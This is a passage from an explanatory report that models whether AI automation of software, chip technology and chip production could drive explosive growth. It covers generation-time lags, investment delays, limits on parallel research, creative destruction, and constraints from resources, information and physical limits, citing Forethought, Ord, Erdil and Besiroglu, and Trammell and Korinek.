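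This works only if experiments at a given level of capability stay useful. If experiments have to match the best model, better software doesn't help, because it makes that model harder to match by the same factor. Forethought notes that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute for ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it apparently hasn't.

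That evidence is weaker if new methods work best in large training runs, because the growth in training runs could have hidden a slowdown in research. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the compute available for training. In that case, with a fixed number of chips, AI would eventually stop improving no matter how many algorithms its researchers found. But they add that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their companies kept building larger ones. With a fixed number of chips, researchers might look for a different kind of improvement.

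A more direct measurement comes from *TasteVal* (2026), which varied how much Claude Opus 5.0 could think while it analysed results and planned experiments. More thinking made its research more compute-efficient across four settings. The most thorough setting was 1.38 times as efficient as the next one and cost 53% more in total, but the 95% range for that ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the last step may have brought no gain. Thinking seems to replace some compute, but the experiment covers a small range compared with the thousandfold increases in an explosion.

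In the same 2025 analysis, Forethought put the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. To count as an explosion, software improvements would have to match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, without more hardware.

### Forethought's odds for the three loops

In March 2025, Forethought also estimated the probability that AI progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated the work in each loop. These estimates are judgements that Forethought labels very rough, and they don't account for regulation or other deliberate slowdowns.

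| Loop | Forethought's view of r | Alone | Together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | robustly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

For chip technology, Forethought starts from the historical value of r, about 5, and lowers it to 3 to count only the contribution of thinking. It then roughly doubles that figure, because more compute can train smarter AI as well as run more copies, and cuts the result to about 4 because easy improvements run out. For chip production, Forethought argues that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is already about 1, and any improvement in the robots' design raises it.

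Forethought adds up the r values of the loops involved, as the four-term condition does under full automation. Its combined probabilities are lower than they would be if the loops were independent, because the same facts could weaken several loops at once. If greater intelligence added little to research, for example, AI would be slower at improving software, chips and robots. Forethought's figure for the first two loops combined is 75%. If they were independent, with chances of 50% and 65%, at least one would accelerate 82% of the time, even before counting cases where two loops too weak to accelerate alone do so together.

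## What could stop growth even if the inequality holds?

The combined-returns inequality depends only on how much each round of reinvestment adds. It leaves out how long a round takes, how much research can usefully happen at once, and whether firms would want to pay for it. It also leaves out any shortage of land, energy or information. Some of these omissions matter only for the literal infinity, but others could keep growth modest. (Essential human tasks, a shortage of compute for experiments, and a fall in saving could also weaken the loop, as earlier sections explained.)

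### How long does a round take?

In an equation such as dA/dt = A², a gain in knowledge speeds up research immediately, but in reality somebody first has to train a new model or build a new factory. Ord uses "generation time" for the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

The simplest illustration is an equation with a fixed lag τ:

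dA/dt = A(t−τ)^p, with p above one

Here A(t−τ) is the level of knowledge at a time τ earlier. Let p be 2 and τ one year, and suppose A was 1 until now. Without the lag, A would become infinite after exactly one year. With the lag, growth during the first year depends only on A in the year before, which was 1, so A rises in a straight line to 2. Growth in the second year depends only on A during the first, and A reaches 4.3. It is 13 after three years and 78 after four.

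Each year's growth depends on an earlier year, when A was finite, so each year adds only a finite amount. Only finitely many years pass before any given date, so A never becomes infinite. Still, once A is large, its number of digits roughly doubles every year, so growth is roughly double-exponential.

A singularity becomes possible again if the generation time shrinks. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI does the research that doubles the speed of computers, and faster computers make the AI researchers faster. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years.

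A singularity requires the generation time to shrink fast enough that infinitely many rounds take a finite total time. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, then a thousand rounds take 7.5 years and a million take 14. The total has no upper limit, so there is no singularity however much each round adds. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, infinitely many rounds take about 101 years. A then becomes infinite even if each round adds less than the one before, as long as the additions have no finite sum. Ord concludes that a singularity depends more on shortening the rounds than on increasing the gain from each.

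Doubling times can be misleading here, because in the equation with a one-year lag, the doubling time of A falls towards zero even though the lag stays the same.

Actual lags vary enormously. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades and designing a better training method takes months, while rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. Among the three loops for AI, Davidson and colleagues expect the shortest lags in software and the longest in chip production, which requires new factories. The fastest loops may not go far by themselves. An AI that keeps rewriting only the software around its model would probably run out of improvements soon.

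It therefore seems safe to assume that the generation time has some minimum, which rules out a singularity. But growth could still become very fast. If each round improved AI by 20% and took at least a month, AI could improve ninefold a year. With a minimum of a week, it could improve 13,000-fold. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. Ord thinks growth could plausibly start as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as machines shorten the rounds, and then continue as a much faster exponential until AI approached some upper limit.

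### Delays in investment

Erdil and Besiroglu study a different kind of delay, in which investment responds gradually to higher output. In their model, people plan to invest sY, and actual investment, I, moves towards the plan at a rate η:

dK/dt = I

dI/dt = η(sY − I)

Y = AK

Machines make all the goods and technology, A, is constant, so growth is exponential and there is no singularity to prevent. Without a delay, output would grow at the rate sA. With one, it grows at

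(η/2)(√(1 + 4sA/η) − 1)

The average delay is 1/η. The table shows its effect on an economy that would otherwise grow by 30% a year.

| Average delay | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 1 year | 24% |
| 3 years | 19% |
| 10 years | 13% |

When η equals sA, growth is 62% of what it would be without a delay. Erdil and Besiroglu think the average delay is probably a few years and consider its effect small compared with the uncertainty about s and A. But they define explosive growth as at least 30% a year, and a three-year delay would put this economy's growth well below that.

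In the economy where knowledge also grows, the same kind of delay postpones the singularity but doesn't prevent it, because a gradual response has no minimum lag. A small part of any new spending takes effect almost at once, and as growth speeds up, that part accounts for more and more of the feedback.

Matching exponents, as before, confirms this. When α, β and ξ are all one half, knowledge grows as (T−t)^(−6) and capital as (T−t)^(−8), where the powers were −4 and −6 without the delay. For other values, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to A raised to the power

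(ξ − β(1−α))/(1 − α + 2ξ)

The only change from the earlier formula is 2ξ instead of ξ in the denominator. The numerator is the same, so the combined-returns inequality is still the threshold. With all three exponents at one half and knowledge growing by 2% a year, the explosion would be 300 years away on this path, compared with 200 without the delay. In practice the difference would be smaller, because a delay of a few years hardly matters while growth is slow.

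Real investment probably combines both kinds of delay. A chip factory with spare capacity can fill a new order quickly, but once it is full, further growth has to wait for a new factory, which takes some minimum time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China's economy grew about 10% a year for a sustained period while it was catching up with richer countries, and that its growth peaked at about 15%. They don't think it far-fetched that an economy in which AI also helps build the factories could double that peak.

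### How much research can happen at once?

If experiments have to be done in sequence, the growth rate of knowledge may have a ceiling. In that case, λ falls towards zero as research input grows, and ξ falls with it.

This ceiling removes the singularity, but its effect on output depends on how much of production can be automated. Suppose knowledge can grow by at most 3% a year and the population is constant. With α = 0.4, output growth settles at 3/0.6, or 5% a year. If machines make all the goods, growth is double-exponential, as before, and the growth rate eventually doubles every 23 years.

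The ceiling might also rise as technology improves. Trammell and Korinek write this as g_A ∝ h(A) f(K), where f levels off as capital accumulates and h(A) sets the height of the ceiling. Once there is enough capital, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to h(A). If h rises as any positive power of A, growth is hyperbolic again. If it rises only as the logarithm of A, growth is double-exponential, and if it stops rising, growth is exponential. Trammell and Korinek say we can only speculate about which of these is closest to the truth.

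The ceiling may well be higher for machines than for people. Human researchers have separate brains that exchange information slowly, while more computing power can go into one larger, well-connected AI system. Trammell and Korinek compare ignoring this to estimating the benefits of a larger population while assuming that everyone must live on a separate farm. Faster chips also shorten experiments run on computers, though they do much less to shorten a trial of a new wheat variety, which still has to wait for the harvest.

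### Would firms pay for the research?

Many lab equipment models avoid an explosion through creative destruction, in which rivals end each innovator's profits by coming up with something better. Suppose an innovation costs as much as five years of the profits it brings, and the interest rate is 5%. If rivals replace innovations at an average rate of x per year, a new one is worth 1/(0.05 + x) years of profits. Firms expand research until this value falls to the cost:

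1/(0.05 + x) = 5, which gives x = 0.15

An innovation then lasts about seven years on average. If that average were any shorter, research would lose money, even with plenty of machines available to do it.

Automation can raise this limit by making research cheaper. If an innovation cost only half a year of profits, firms could profitably replace each other's products about twice a year. But for innovation to keep accelerating, its cost would have to keep falling toward zero relative to profits, because otherwise market incentives alone would prevent a singularity.

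Automation could even slow growth. Trammell and Korinek describe a model, from the appendix to Aghion and colleagues' chapter, in which each innovation takes two stages of research and AI speeds up only one of them. Faster progress in that stage shortens the time during which a success in the other stage earns profits. Firms therefore invest less in the stage that AI cannot speed up, and overall growth falls.

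These results depend on who pays for research and who owns the outcome. A government could fund research that firms find unprofitable, or give innovators a claim on the profits of the products that replace theirs. A company that makes every version of a product loses less when a new version replaces the old one. Growth can also accelerate without more frequent innovation if each innovation is a bigger improvement than the last. So creative destruction is a reason to doubt that an unassisted market would produce explosive growth, but it does not make such growth technically impossible.

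### Land, energy and minerals

Trammell and Korinek see no appreciable rise in natural resources' share of income. If that share stayed at 5%, full automation of production would raise α to 0.95 instead of 1, so ξ/β would have to exceed 0.05. If machines also do all the research, the economy-wide estimate of 0.32 for the returns to research is far above that threshold. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the 5% resource share lowers the exponent on A in the growth rate of knowledge from 1 to 0.8. Starting from 2% knowledge growth and leaving out depreciation, the explosion would come in 62 years instead of 50.

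A 5% resource share removes the singularity if machines contribute very little to research. With β = 3 and ξ = 0.1, an economy with no scarce resources would still reach a singularity after several centuries. With the resource share, the sum is 0.98, which is below 1, so growth eventually fades.

Growth would also stop accelerating if knowledge could grow only at a constant rate, as it would under a fixed ceiling on parallel research. Output would then grow steadily at 1/0.05, or 20, times the rate of technology. That is still much faster than with a capital exponent of one third, where the multiplier is only 1.5. If technology improved by 1% a year, output would grow by 20% a year instead of 1.5%.

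This assumes a constant resource share, which requires an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and other inputs. If the elasticity is below one, the share rises as machines become more plentiful, so α falls. When machines do all the work, α is one minus the resource share, so the inequality holds only while that share is below ξ/β.

If resources become no more productive, their share is 5% multiplied by

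(Y/Y₀)^((1−σ)/σ)

where Y₀ is today's output and σ is now the elasticity between resources and everything else. The table uses this formula to show how much output could grow before the share reached 32%, the point at which the inequality fails if machines do all the research and r is 0.32. The last column gives the absolute limit, where resources receive all income.

| Elasticity σ | Output when the inequality fails | Maximum output |
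|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2 times today's | 3.6 times today's |
| 0.5 | 6.4 times | 20 times |
| 0.7 | 76 times | about 1,100 times |

Research can raise these limits by finding ways to make more from the same land and energy. Trammell and Korinek show that in the long run, output is proportional to how productively the economy uses its resources. The condition for hyperbolic growth is then λ > β, the same as when people made all the goods. If λ is below β, growth eventually slows even though machines do all the production and research, but it could accelerate for a long time first.

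How soon that happens depends on σ, which seems to vary with the time available. Trammell and Korinek report that estimates of σ for energy are often well below one over short periods and rise considerably over longer ones. They take this as a sign that the resource share has stayed low only because people kept developing technology that saves resources. An explosion would leave little calendar time to adapt, which makes the low estimates more worrying. However, faster research would also find adaptations sooner.

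Physical limits look less worrying. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, and more than five thousand times as much by Trammell and Korinek's. Only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up. The rare earth metals used in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so the main obstacle to getting more of them is the energy needed to extract them.

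Even if output required land and energy in fixed proportions, it could grow 67-fold before buildings covered all the habitable land. At 30% growth a year, that would take 16 years. The calculation ignores farming and nature, which also need land, but it suggests that limits on land and energy would end a period of very fast growth rather than prevent it.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the beginning of agriculture, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, when population stopped keeping up with output. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. The figure is hardly more than a guess because it rests on one past case. After looking at land, energy and capital in detail, they lower this estimate and judge it unlikely (10–33%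 on their scale) that such a bottleneck would block explosive growth.

### Information from the real economy

AI researchers may run short of information from the real economy, such as which parts of an engine wear out first. This would limit progress if information and research effort are gross complements. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI improved so quickly in recent years partly because developers found ways to use the vast amount of text on the internet.

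A shortage of information is a bigger problem for an explosion driven by software alone than for one involving the whole economy. Better software on a fixed stock of chips can multiply the number of AI researchers within months, but the economy outside the data centre produces little more information in that time. This limits research input, so a software singularity is impossible unless AI can generate the missing information itself. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on such checks, and that AI may stop improving at tasks that lack them.

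In the loop through the whole economy, a larger output generates more information, though perhaps not in proportion. A second identical factory probably teaches engineers less than the first one did. Suppose a 1% increase in output produces only μ% more useful information, with μ below one. Research input is then proportional to Y^μ, and the condition for hyperbolic growth becomes

α + μλ/β > 1

With α = 0.4 and λ/β = 1, the sum is 1.4 if μ is 1 but only 0.9 if μ is 0.5. The need for real-world information can therefore remove the singularity here too, though a higher α makes up for a lower μ. With α = 0.95, even a μ of 0.2 is enough for a singularity at the economy-wide r of 0.32.

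Some information also takes time to collect. Nobody can observe the effects of taking a drug for ten years in less than ten years, unless a simulation becomes good enough to replace the trial. Where research depends on such results, the wait for them sets a minimum generation time.

### Physical limits

The inequality treats β as constant, so ideas get harder to find at the same rate at every level of technology. If there are only finitely many useful ideas, β must eventually rise without limit, as Trammell and Korinek point out, and knowledge must stop growing. An economy can therefore satisfy the inequality today and fail it later. Ord compares this to exponential growth that turns out to be the beginning of an S-curve.

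The physical limits to growth are very far away. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that physics would allow about 10^40 calculations a year on Earth. At 10^23 a year for each brain, that could support 10^17 virtual workers, about ten million times the current human population. Even if each worker also used as much energy as a person does today, there would be room for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. They put the chance that physical limits would block explosive growth this century at 1–10%.

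Progress could stop much earlier for less fundamental reasons. Ord lists several, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. The best possible silicon chip may still be far less efficient than physics allows. AI might find a way past each of these limits, but only if it is already good enough at research when it reaches them.

Output and computing power can't become infinite, because they require energy and materials. Some other quantities can become infinite without breaking any physical law. One of Ord's examples is the average time between an AI system's mistakes, which is infinite if the system never makes one.

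Growth could stay fast for a while even after knowledge stopped growing, as long as machines could do all the work and the economy could keep building more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing hardware to match one human worker costs about $15,000, assuming that AI software is as efficient as the brain. If people invested 20% of output, the economy would grow by 30% a year without technological progress. This growth rate leaves out depreciation and the cost of robot bodies, and it depends heavily on how much computation the brain does. If the brain does ten times as much as they assume, the same formula gives growth of 6% a year.

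If growth is hyperbolic until it hits a limit, the height of the limit has little effect on when the fast phase ends. With an exponent ε of 0.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, knowledge reaches 100 times its starting level after 90 years and 10,000 times after 99, so raising the limit a hundredfold would prolong growth by only nine years.
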